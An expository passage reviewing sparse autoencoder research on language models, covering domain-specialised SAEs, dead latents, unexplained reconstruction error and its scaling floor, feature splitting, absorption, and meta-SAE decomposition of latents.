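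Covering a single subject well takes less compute than trying to cover every subject. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) took an existing SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a large web collection, and continued training the SAE on that text. They then checked whether each token in the physics papers was among the ten tokens that some latent promotes most strongly. The specialised SAE covered many more of the rare tokens than one that had continued training on general web text.

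They also changed the loss. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so an SAE can do well while ignoring rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average with

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples and $t$ sets how much the worst examples count. Take two examples with losses of 1 and 5. Their average is 3, but with $t = 1$ the formula gives 4.3, and as $t$ grows it approaches 5. With a large $t$, the SAE covered still more of the rare tokens. The price was broader latents, which are less suitable for precise control, and in a test on a very small model the average error went up slightly.

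Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues kept the original catalogue and added to it. As Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, explain, they trained a second SAE with 1,024 latents to predict what the first one failed to reconstruct on a chosen kind of text, then summed the two outputs. These are their results for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

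| Text | Variance explained by the general SAE | With 1,024 extra latents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

On general text, the figure was 71.9% before the additions and stayed within 0.2 points of that after each one. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept had to be common in Claude's training data or in the SAE's for an SAE to find it, because the two sets of text were very similar. Koriagin and colleagues' result helps with this question because they changed only the SAE's data and kept the model fixed. The improvement suggests that much of the missing material was already in the model, and that the general SAE had seen too little text that used it.

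They also tried retraining the whole general SAE on UN debates. It then explained 85.0% of the variance on the debates but only 51.5% on general text, so improving the catalogue's coverage of the debates meant losing some of what it had covered before.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) makes the boldest claim for specialised catalogues, that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. Its SAEs, trained for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope, a set of general SAEs for the same models. The medical latents it lists include ones for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, whereas its examples from Gemma Scope include latents for the words "often" and "get".

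O'Neill and colleagues measured how well their SAEs reconstructed activations and how well written descriptions predicted when latents would be active. Neither result shows how many medical concepts have an entry. A medical version of the borough test would come closer. Researchers would list diseases that Gemma can describe and count how many have a latent.

Somebody also has to choose the subject of a specialised SAE. It is a sensible tool for a hospital that wants to know how a model represents diseases, but it cannot reveal a gap in a subject nobody thought to check.

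### Fewer wasted latents

Only live latents count towards the threshold, so keeping more latents alive would extend a catalogue without enlarging the dictionary. A latent dies when the encoder's value for it is negative on every input. ReLU then always sets it to zero, and small changes to the latent's weights don't affect the loss, so training can't improve it and it stays inactive. Remedies such as periodically resetting dead latents require extra compute.

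Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose changing the penalty instead. After a warm-up period, the new penalty is weaker for regularly active latents than for idle ones. They also add a term that grows with the square of each latent's activity, so that small changes in the input don't abruptly change which latents are active. In an artificial test with very similar feature directions, over 95% of the latents in a common SAE design ended up dead, compared with about 41% in theirs. They also report fewer dead latents on two open language models, with reconstructions about as good as those of other designs.

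If all 33.5 million latents in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had been alive, the rule would put the threshold at about once in 34 million tokens instead of once in 12 million. This improvement is worthwhile, but it is less than a factor of three, far too little to reach concepts that appear once in a billion tokens.

These later experiments used only open language models with at most about 9 billion parameters, and did not repeat the borough test. In August 2025, O'Neill and colleagues were still citing the 60% figure from Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence of how much SAEs miss. It is unclear whether anyone has since measured coverage on a newer production model. The 60% figure cannot be assumed to apply to a newer model, which may know many more rare concepts and whose coverage would depend on the number of live latents in its own catalogue.

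## What is in the activity that the catalogue fails to reconstruct?

Tests like the borough test can only check a catalogue for concepts that someone has thought to list. Researchers can also look for gaps without a list by running an activation through the SAE and subtracting the reconstruction from the original. The difference is the part of the activation that the catalogue does not account for.

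Researchers often call the missing material "dark matter", but they mean two different things by it. Chris Olah used it for features that nobody has extracted yet, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), two months after the Sonnet paper. He pointed out that that paper's largest SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which of its streets cross. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, the model probably has at least a hundred times more features than the catalogue, and the missing ones are correspondingly rare. Olah compared SAEs to a telescope that at first showed only the brightest stars. He thought most features might be too rare to find without much more efficient methods.

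*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Researchers can measure this kind of dark matter exactly because they have both the activation and the reconstruction. It includes the effect of any missing features and all other reconstruction errors. The three-colour SAE described earlier had a latent for green but failed to reconstruct green when red was present, so its dark matter contained a feature that was in the catalogue.

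### How large the error is

Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Variance is an average of squared lengths, so the length of a typical error is the square root of that share:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}} = \sqrt{1-0.65} \approx 0.59$$

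The error vector is therefore up to 0.59 times as long as the centred activation (the activation minus its average). This length shrinks slowly as the SAE explains more of the variance. An SAE would have to explain about 91% of the variance to halve it, and at 99% the error would still be a tenth as long as the centred activation.

A feature's share of the variance depends on how often it is present and how strongly, so the missing 35% of the variance does not imply that 35% of Claude's concepts are missing. A feature that appears at strength 10 once in ten million tokens adds 0.00001 to the average squared length. One that appears at strength 1 on every tenth token adds about 0.1, which is ten thousand times as much. An SAE could therefore lack millions of rare features and lose hardly any variance.

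On the other hand, many rare features can together account for a lot of variance. In the earlier illustration with a billion concepts, those missing from the largest catalogue made up about a fifth of all concept occurrences in text. If every occurrence contributed equally to the variance, missing concepts would account for roughly 20 of the 35 percentage points of unexplained variance, and something else would have to explain the rest. The illustration is too crude to estimate the real share, but it shows that the two kinds of dark matter could overlap a good deal without being the same.

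### What the model loses without it

To test whether the unexplained part is just noise that the model ignores, researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the later layers continue from there. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) reports this test on GPT-4. With the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), also lists this among the work's limitations.

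The same SAE got 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) with the loss when every activation at that layer is zero:

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{SAE}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the normal loss is 2 and zeroing the layer raises it to 12. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.18 then scores (12 − 2.18) / (12 − 2), or 98.2%. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with compute because a model with its residual stream zeroed predicts so badly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

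Loss falls slowly as developers add compute, so a tenfold difference in compute can correspond to a modest difference in loss. The compute figure therefore does not mean that 90% of what GPT-4 had learned was in the error. But developers pay a great deal for such modest differences, and this difference in loss came from replacing the activations at a single layer.

Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors damaged a model's predictions more than errors of the same length in random directions. In later studies, the difference disappeared when the artificial errors pointed from one real activation towards another. This suggests that SAE errors lie largely in directions along which the model's activations normally vary, as one would expect if they contain information that the model uses.

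### An error that levels off above zero

If missing features were the only cause of the error, larger catalogues should eventually remove it. Gao and colleagues tested how the error changes with size, using a design called TopK. In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no sparsity penalty. They trained SAEs of different sizes on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling. The share of variance left unexplained closely followed this formula, in which $n$ is the number of latents:

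$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The second term does not contain $n$, so it stays the same however large the dictionary becomes. With 32 active latents the formula simplifies to

$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of latents cuts the first term by about 31% and leaves the 0.20 untouched:

| Latents (32 active per token) | Part that shrinks | Floor | Variance unexplained |
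|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 42% |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 30% |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 25% |

The last two rows extend the trend beyond the sizes of the SAEs used to fit it. Gao and colleagues could not train their 16-million-latent SAE long enough for its error to stop falling, so they left it out of the series. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that mapping all the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. If the formula held that far, even a trillion latents would leave about 22% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

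Allowing more active latents lowers the floor, but it is still about 0.16 with 512 active. The formula applies only while $k$, the number of active latents, is small compared with the number of dimensions in the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial once an SAE can use about as many latents as there are dimensions.

Gao and colleagues had not been sure that reconstruction error should have a floor. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features, with completely unstructured noise as the extreme case. Noise has no recurring directions for a dictionary to learn, so adding latents would hardly reduce that error.

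The floor is best understood as a trend across the SAE sizes that researchers can train, and the trend might bend again at sizes nobody has reached. It cannot be a strict mathematical limit because, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely large SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible direction. Such a catalogue would be useless, since it would list the activations themselves without showing how they are built.

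### Errors that follow a pattern

Engels and colleagues studied the errors because of this floor. They used existing SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to look for patterns in the errors and the rest to check whether the patterns held.

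They began with the size of the error. For each SAE, they looked for one fixed set of weights $\mathbf{a}$ that would predict the squared length of the error from the activation:

$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} \approx \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$$

The best weights explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in error size, with the weakest results in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the length of the activation vector, did much worse in most layers.

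They then tried to predict the whole error vector with a fixed matrix $\mathbf{B}$ such that $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. This is harder, since the prediction has to match the vector's direction as well as its length. The best matrices accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors. The share was lower for SAEs with more latents and for those with more active at a time.

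Missing features would explain why both kinds of prediction worked. Neither would have worked if the errors were random noise added by the SAE. Imagine a model with three features at right angles (red, green and blue) and an SAE that lacks a latent for blue. When red has strength 2 and blue has strength 3, the activation is (2, 0, 3), the reconstruction is (2, 0, 0), and the error is (0, 0, 3). The error is always the third number of the activation, which a fixed matrix can pick out. If blue always has strength 3 when it is present, the squared error is either 0 or 9, which is three times the third number, so fixed weights can predict the error's size as well.

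Real features are not all perpendicular, which makes predictions less exact, but Engels and colleagues found that they could predict the squared length of the activations themselves almost perfectly in this way. They took this as support for the linear representation hypothesis, since a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular directions would be similarly predictable.

Their third comparison was between SAEs of different sizes at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They predicted a larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's error on the same token by a single constant. The predictions were accurate, although less so when the SAEs differed more in size. Larger SAEs mostly had high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

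The ranking of tokens from easy to hard to reconstruct changed little with a larger catalogue, so much of the error on a typical token probably comes from something that additional latents do not fix. If missing concepts caused most of the error, a larger catalogue that gained a latent for a rare fruit should do much better on tokens about that fruit and no better elsewhere, which would change the ranking.

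### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues used the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ to divide the error into two parts. The linear part, $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$, is what the matrix predicts. The nonlinear part is what remains unexplained after adding this prediction to the reconstruction. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, the nonlinear part stayed a roughly constant share of the total variance as the number of latents grew, with the number of active latents held fixed. The improvement came almost entirely from the linear part. At four other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat in larger SAEs, but those layers had too few SAEs to be certain.

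The researchers then went a step further and estimated how much of the linear part would disappear if SAEs kept growing. They fitted a curve with a floor to the total error, as Gao and colleagues had done, and assumed that the nonlinear part would stay flat. The floor came out higher than the nonlinear part. This gave them three quantities, here with invented numbers for an SAE that leaves 30% of the variance unexplained:

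| Component | How to obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Total error minus the estimated floor | 30% − 22% = 8% |
| Linear error | Estimated floor minus the nonlinear part | 22% − 12% = 10% |
| Nonlinear error | What the reconstruction and linear prediction leave unexplained | 12% |

Only the total and the nonlinear error in this table were measured. The other two depend on where the curve would level off, which nobody has observed. The name "absent features" is also an interpretation. Larger SAEs may remove this error by learning features that smaller ones lacked, but they can also reduce error by splitting an existing latent into more precise ones.

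"Nonlinear error" could easily suggest that the model has features that do not lie along straight directions. Engels and colleagues offer a different explanation. They treat an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense remainder, which could be noise or some structure that few directions can capture. The SAE's error then has three sources:

$$\text{error} = \text{missing features} + \text{dense remainder} + \text{error that the SAE introduces}$$

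They suspect that missing features and the dense remainder make up most of the linear part, and that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear part. Suppose the SAE in the last example had a blue latent that ignored anything weaker than 1, as most of the SAEs in the study have thresholds of this kind. It would leave out blue at 0.9, giving an error of 0.9, but reconstruct blue at 3 with no error. No fixed matrix can predict both errors, because it would have to multiply 0.9 by one and 3 by zero. The model's features in this example are linear, so the nonlinear error comes only from the SAE.

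To test whether their method could tell these sources apart, Engels and colleagues needed activations with known features, so they treated one SAE's reconstructions as if they were a model's activations. They added noise to these activations to represent the dense remainder, and noise to the SAE's output to represent introduced error. Their estimates of the two amounts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true values. When they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without added noise. The method therefore works only if a model's real features are arranged somewhat like an SAE's latents, and nobody can check this without already knowing the features.

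More direct evidence that the linear and nonlinear parts differ comes from training a new SAE on each. The researchers chose an SAE whose error divided about equally between the two parts. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part. The latents trained on the nonlinear part were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, according to an automated test similar to Anthropic's. Both results fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. But the differences are small, and the SAE trained on the nonlinear part still explained 41% of its variance, so that part contains some structure.

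Engels and colleagues also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction to see how much the model's predictions recovered. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size. So even if the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error, someone who analyses the model through the reconstruction can't ignore that error.

### Layers with curved activations

The shape of the activations may be another reason more latents help so little. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) studied all 844 SAEs that Google released for the residual stream of the same two Gemma models, across all 68 layers. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows and compared this rate with several measurements of the activations' geometry.

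The most important of these measurements are intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from an activation and still be among other activations. Curvature is how much the surface formed by the activations bends. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two whether it is flat or rolled up, but only the rolled sheet is curved.

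SAEs improved more slowly with size in layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. In Gemma 2 9B, one measure of curvature alone explained 93% of the variation between layers. Geometry changes gradually from layer to layer, so this could have been a side effect of depth. To test this, Zaher and colleagues left out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their rates of improvement from the remaining layers. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted these rates better than any formula based on depth, explaining 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other.

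Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise together in real models, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The researchers created 150 artificial surfaces, varying the two independently, and trained SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on each. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how quickly the error fell, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

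The proposed mechanism is geometric. An SAE with $k$ active latents adds up $k$ directions, so its reconstructions with those latents all lie in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions. A curved surface departs from any flat approximation, and the gap grows roughly with the square of the distance from the point where they touch. Curvature forces an error only when the surface bends through more dimensions than the active latents can cover. The circle of weekdays described earlier lies in a flat plane, so two active latents are enough to reach any point on it.

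These results make it plausible that part of the floor comes from the activations and would affect any dictionary of straight directions with few active at a time. But most layers had SAEs of only two widths in common, too few to estimate a floor, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate one at only six layers, three in each model. The floors were higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher, but with so few layers, the orders would match in both models by chance one time in 36. The amount of training also varied with the size of the SAE, and the researchers left open whether the floor would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

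### How much of the error comes from the training method

Some of the unexplained variance comes from how researchers train SAEs. The clearest example is shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty biases latents downward. Shrinkage affected the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, and it increases the error even when an SAE has found the right directions. In June 2024, a month after announcing its map, Anthropic tested two designs that reduce shrinkage, TopK and Gated SAEs. Both had clearly lower errors than the older design at similar numbers of active latents, even though Anthropic had spent less effort optimising them. A better SAE could therefore probably have explained more than 65% of the variance with the same number of active latents, though it is unclear how much more.

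Dead latents are another fault that researchers can reduce. Gao and colleagues found that without precautions, up to 90% of latents died, which substantially increased the error. They cut the share to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and training dead latents to predict the remaining error. In Anthropic's largest SAE, the share was about 65%.

Better training does not seem to remove the floor, though. Gao and colleagues found theirs with TopK SAEs, which have no penalty to cause shrinkage and had few dead latents. The SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied also used newer designs. Their Gemma reconstructions were still about 10% shorter than the activations, so the researchers checked whether the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ was only correcting for this. If it had been, its predictions would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activations,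 with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

The encoder could also cause the error, since it has to choose the active latents in a single step. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower method that selects latents one after another, while keeping the dictionary fixed. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The result suggests that the encoder doesn't cause most of the error, but it is not conclusive because they did not retrain the dictionary to suit the new method.

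Information from elsewhere in the model predicted the error somewhat better. Reconstructions from the preceding layer and from the components that feed into the residual stream predicted up to about 10% of the total error at one layer, and between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part. The error therefore cannot be pure noise, though most of it remained unexplained.

One could also let more latents be active, but the catalogue may become harder to read. When Anthropic allowed 100 active latents per token in one test, dozens of them were active on more than a tenth of all tokens and mostly had no clear meaning. With fewer active latents, the newer designs produced latents about as readable as the older ones. In a blind comparison of 100 latents, Anthropic's researchers could see no difference between designs despite the large differences in error. They warned that fixing shrinkage might greatly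 lower the error without changing the directions in the catalogue. In that case, a concept missing from the old catalogue would still be missing from the new one.

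## Does a larger catalogue find new features or divide the old ones?

A larger SAE fills some of the gaps in a smaller SAE's catalogue, but many of its extra latents only divide features that the smaller SAE had already found. The number of latents can therefore grow much faster than the range of concepts they cover.

### From one latent to three, and from one to eleven

Bricken and colleagues found an early example in their one-layer model. Base64 is a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third showed no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for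 six spaces. The third latent's strongest examples contained base64 that decodes to readable text, while those of the other two did not.

Researchers call this feature splitting, where several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent from a smaller SAE. In this case the split revealed something about the model that nobody had thought to look for. The latents also supported different predictions. The digit latent gave little support to another digit as the next token, probably because the tokenizer would have merged consecutive digits into one token.

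The same thing happened in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. These SAEs had about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so the number of San Francisco latents grew about as fast as the total. If every latent had split at that rate, the largest SAE would have had almost no latents left for new features.

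The two larger SAEs also had a new group of latents for earthquakes near the San Francisco latents. The smallest SAE had no counterpart there, and even its nearest latents did not seem related to earthquakes. Both examples come from browsing the latents near a few chosen ones, so they don't show whether a larger SAE more often finds new features or divides old ones.

Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing through dictionaries of increasing size and found that latents could both split and merge from one dictionary to the next. The latents therefore do not form a simple tree, and grouping the entries of a large catalogue is not enough to recover a smaller one.

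### Unique, complete and atomic

Bricken and colleagues had raised the possibility that a large enough SAE would find a model's "true features". Leask and colleagues set out to test this idea, and began by stating what such a set would have to be like. They call units canonical if they have three properties:

- They are unique, so there is only one such set.
- They are complete, so nothing the model represents is missing.
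- They are atomic, so none of them divides into simpler units.

The chemical elements are a rough analogy. Chemists in different laboratories arrive at the same list of elements, the list covers all ordinary matter, and chemical reactions cannot break an element down further.

To test for completeness, the researchers moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a technique they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, each with twice as many latents as the one before, from 768 to 98,304. They also used two of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

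Leask and colleagues add latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. They call a latent that lowers the error a novel latent, because it contributes something the smaller SAE lacked, and one that raises the error a reconstruction latent, because it duplicates something the smaller SAE already had. Suppose an activation contains "blue" and "square", each at strength 1 and at right angles to each other, and the smaller SAE reconstructs only the blue part. Its squared error is 1. Adding a latent for "square" lowers the error to 0. Adding a second latent for "blue" instead doubles the blue in the reconstruction to strength 2, which raises the error to 2.

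There are far too many combinations of latents to test them all, so the researchers used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. They counted latent $i$ of the larger SAE as novel if its direction was not close to that of any latent $j$ in the smaller one:

$$\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{large}}, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{small}}\right) < \theta$$

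They set the threshold $\theta$ at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, after checking which latents tended to lower the error.

By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on text where this latent was active than elsewhere, compared with 13% higher for the larger SAE.

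Adding all the novel latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Moving fully to the larger SAE cut it by 18%, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest comes from replacing old latents with their 879 counterparts in the larger SAE, which also usually reduced the number of latents active at a time.

The similarity threshold that separates new latents from old ones is somewhat arbitrary, and a different threshold would have divided them differently. At a similarity of 0.7, about half of a direction's squared length lies along its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, since 0.7² = 0.49. At 0.4, the share is only 16%, so a Gemma latent could count as a reconstruction latent while pointing mostly in a new direction. Even so, a latent like "make sure" would be hard to explain as a refinement of anything in the smaller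 catalogue.

Stitching can only show that the smaller SAE of a pair is incomplete. But the error was still falling at the last doubling, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, so there is no sign that the series had reached a complete set. When the researchers compared SAEs of the same size, 6% of the latents had no close counterpart, so the catalogues were not quite unique either.

### Taking Einstein apart

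Some latents in the larger SAEs were close to several latents in a smaller one. The larger SAE seemed to have combined several concepts into a single latent. Splitting would not explain this pattern, because a latent that had split off from a broader one should mainly resemble that one.

Leask and colleagues took a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 directions and trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents. It used about four meta-latents per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

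To test whether such lists make sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had it pick the latent they belonged to from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the results were only slightly worse.

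This is good evidence that many latents in a large SAE are not atomic, at least as directions. It is less clear whether the model itself represents Einstein by combining these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein latent may be specific to Einstein. Bricken and colleagues also suspected that models give similar directions to features that often occur together and have similar effects on the output. If so, an indivisible Einstein feature would still lie close to "scientist" and "famous", and a meta-SAE would decompose it in much the same way. The meta-latents may not be atomic either, since the meta-SAE was also trained for sparsity.

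### Twenty latents or a hundred

Leask and colleagues attribute the combined latents to the sparsity penalty. They illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe every object with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time.

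Suppose again that "blue" and "square" each have strength 1 and lie at right angles. Two separate latents would each be active at 1, for a total penalty of 2λ, where λ is the weight on sparsity. A single "blue square" latent pointing diagonally between the two directions would be active at √2, by Pythagoras, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both catalogues reconstruct the object perfectly, but the one with combined latents has the lower loss.

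The same calculation works for longer lists:

| What the network represents | Separate latents (active) | Penalty | Combined latents (active) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | 6 (2) | 2λ | 9 (1) | 1.41λ |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes | 20 (2) | 2λ | 100 (1) | 1.41λ |
| 10 colours, 10 shapes, 10 sizes | 30 (3) | 3λ | 1,000 (1) | 1.73λ |

The penalty applies only to active latents, so the 80 extra latents in the second row do not increase it as long as the dictionary has room for them. Someone who counted latents would conclude that the second SAE had found five times as many features, although the network represents the same ten colours and ten shapes in both cases.

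The longer catalogue is also less useful in some ways. It has no entry for "blue", so a researcher who wants to know whether the model is representing something blue has to check ten latents. And if the training data contained no blue stars, nothing in training would have pushed the SAE to learn a latent for them, while the twenty separate latents could still describe one.

An SAE with 60 latents could combine the two approaches, with 20 separate latents and another 40 for the most common combinations. If "blue square" were among the 40, the "blue" latent would no longer need to activate on blue squares. It would activate on nearly everything blue, with a few exceptions missing from its label.

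### A latent for S that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found exceptions of this kind in real language models. They studied the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". But it is inactive on the word "short", although Gemma can identify that word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to various spellings of "short", is active instead.

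To find the missing information about the letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a single direction in the activations. The probe recognised "short" as an S-word, so the model did represent the letter. The "short" latent's direction had only a small component along the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active on this word as the S latent, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off affected the model's choice of the letter S far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

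The researchers call this feature absorption: the specific latent has absorbed the general feature, and the general latent stays inactive. They reproduced it with artificial activations made from four features at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". With this change, the general latent stayed inactive whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions.

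The sparsity penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ, as it did for the blue square. But here the SAE needs no extra latents, because it already had one for "short". Absorption can therefore occur even when the dictionary has no spare latents.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and several of their own for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at a time. Their counts are probably too low because they include only cases where the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent had clearly replaced them. They also could not measure absorption in Gemma's later layers, where the model has already moved information about the letter to another token.

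Not all splitting creates this problem. One SAE had separate latents for words beginning with a capital L and words beginning with a lowercase l, and anyone who wants all L-words can use both. With absorption, a reader who sees the label "starts with S" has no reason to expect that "short" is an exception. Finding the exceptions was possible here because anyone can check a word's first letter, but it would be much harder for a latent that supposedly tracks deception.

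### Attempts at repair

According to Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, frustration with splitting and absorption motivated several newer designs. One is the Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann et al., 2025), which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one and trains each one to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. If a small dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the S latent must also be active on "short", or the small dictionary's reconstruction will lack the first letter. In principle, this keeps specific latents in the outer dictionaries from absorbing more general ones further in, but two latents that enter at the same level could still absorb one another.

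*Tree SAE* (2026) proposes another design for learning hierarchies and tests it partly on Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tasks. It measures combined latents differently, using the average similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour, on the reasoning that very similar latents probably represent the same information. The first-letter tasks are convenient because their answers are certain, but they cover only 26 simple concepts. An SAE that passed them perfectly might still have many exceptions in its latents for more abstract concepts.

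### Why the best dictionary has no hierarchy

When a larger SAE splits a feature, it may have latents for geometry and topology but none for mathematics. Dorrell argues that this probably doesn't show that the model lacks a general concept of mathematics, because dictionary learning splits a hierarchy even when the model represents it.

The argument uses a condition that any two latents must meet if the dictionary is to have the lowest possible loss. Take one latent for "dog" and one for "labrador", and let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions. Write $z_D$ and $z_L$ for their activity on a token and $\bar z_L$ for the average activity of the labrador latent. With only two latents, the condition amounts to

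$$\min \frac{z_L - \bar z_L}{\bar z_L} \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max \frac{z_L - \bar z_L}{\bar z_L}$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the tokens on which the dog latent is inactive.

Suppose the labrador latent is active at strength 1 on 5% of tokens, so that $\bar z_L$ = 0.05. The fraction is then −1 where the latent is inactive and 0.95/0.05 = 19 where it is active. If the two concepts were unrelated, both values would occur on tokens where the dog latent is inactive. The range from −1 to 19 includes every possible value of $-\cos\theta$, so the two latents could have any directions. But every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is inactive whenever the dog latent is, and the fraction is always −1 on those tokens. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so both latents point in the same direction and are in effect one latent. No optimal dictionary can have separate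 directions for a general concept and a special case of it if both latents are active whenever their concepts are present.

Dorrell describes two ways the dictionary can meet the condition. In splitting, it drops "dog" and has a latent for each breed. In absorption, it keeps a "dog" latent that is active only for dogs without a latent of their own. Both work because they make the latents mutually exclusive categories.

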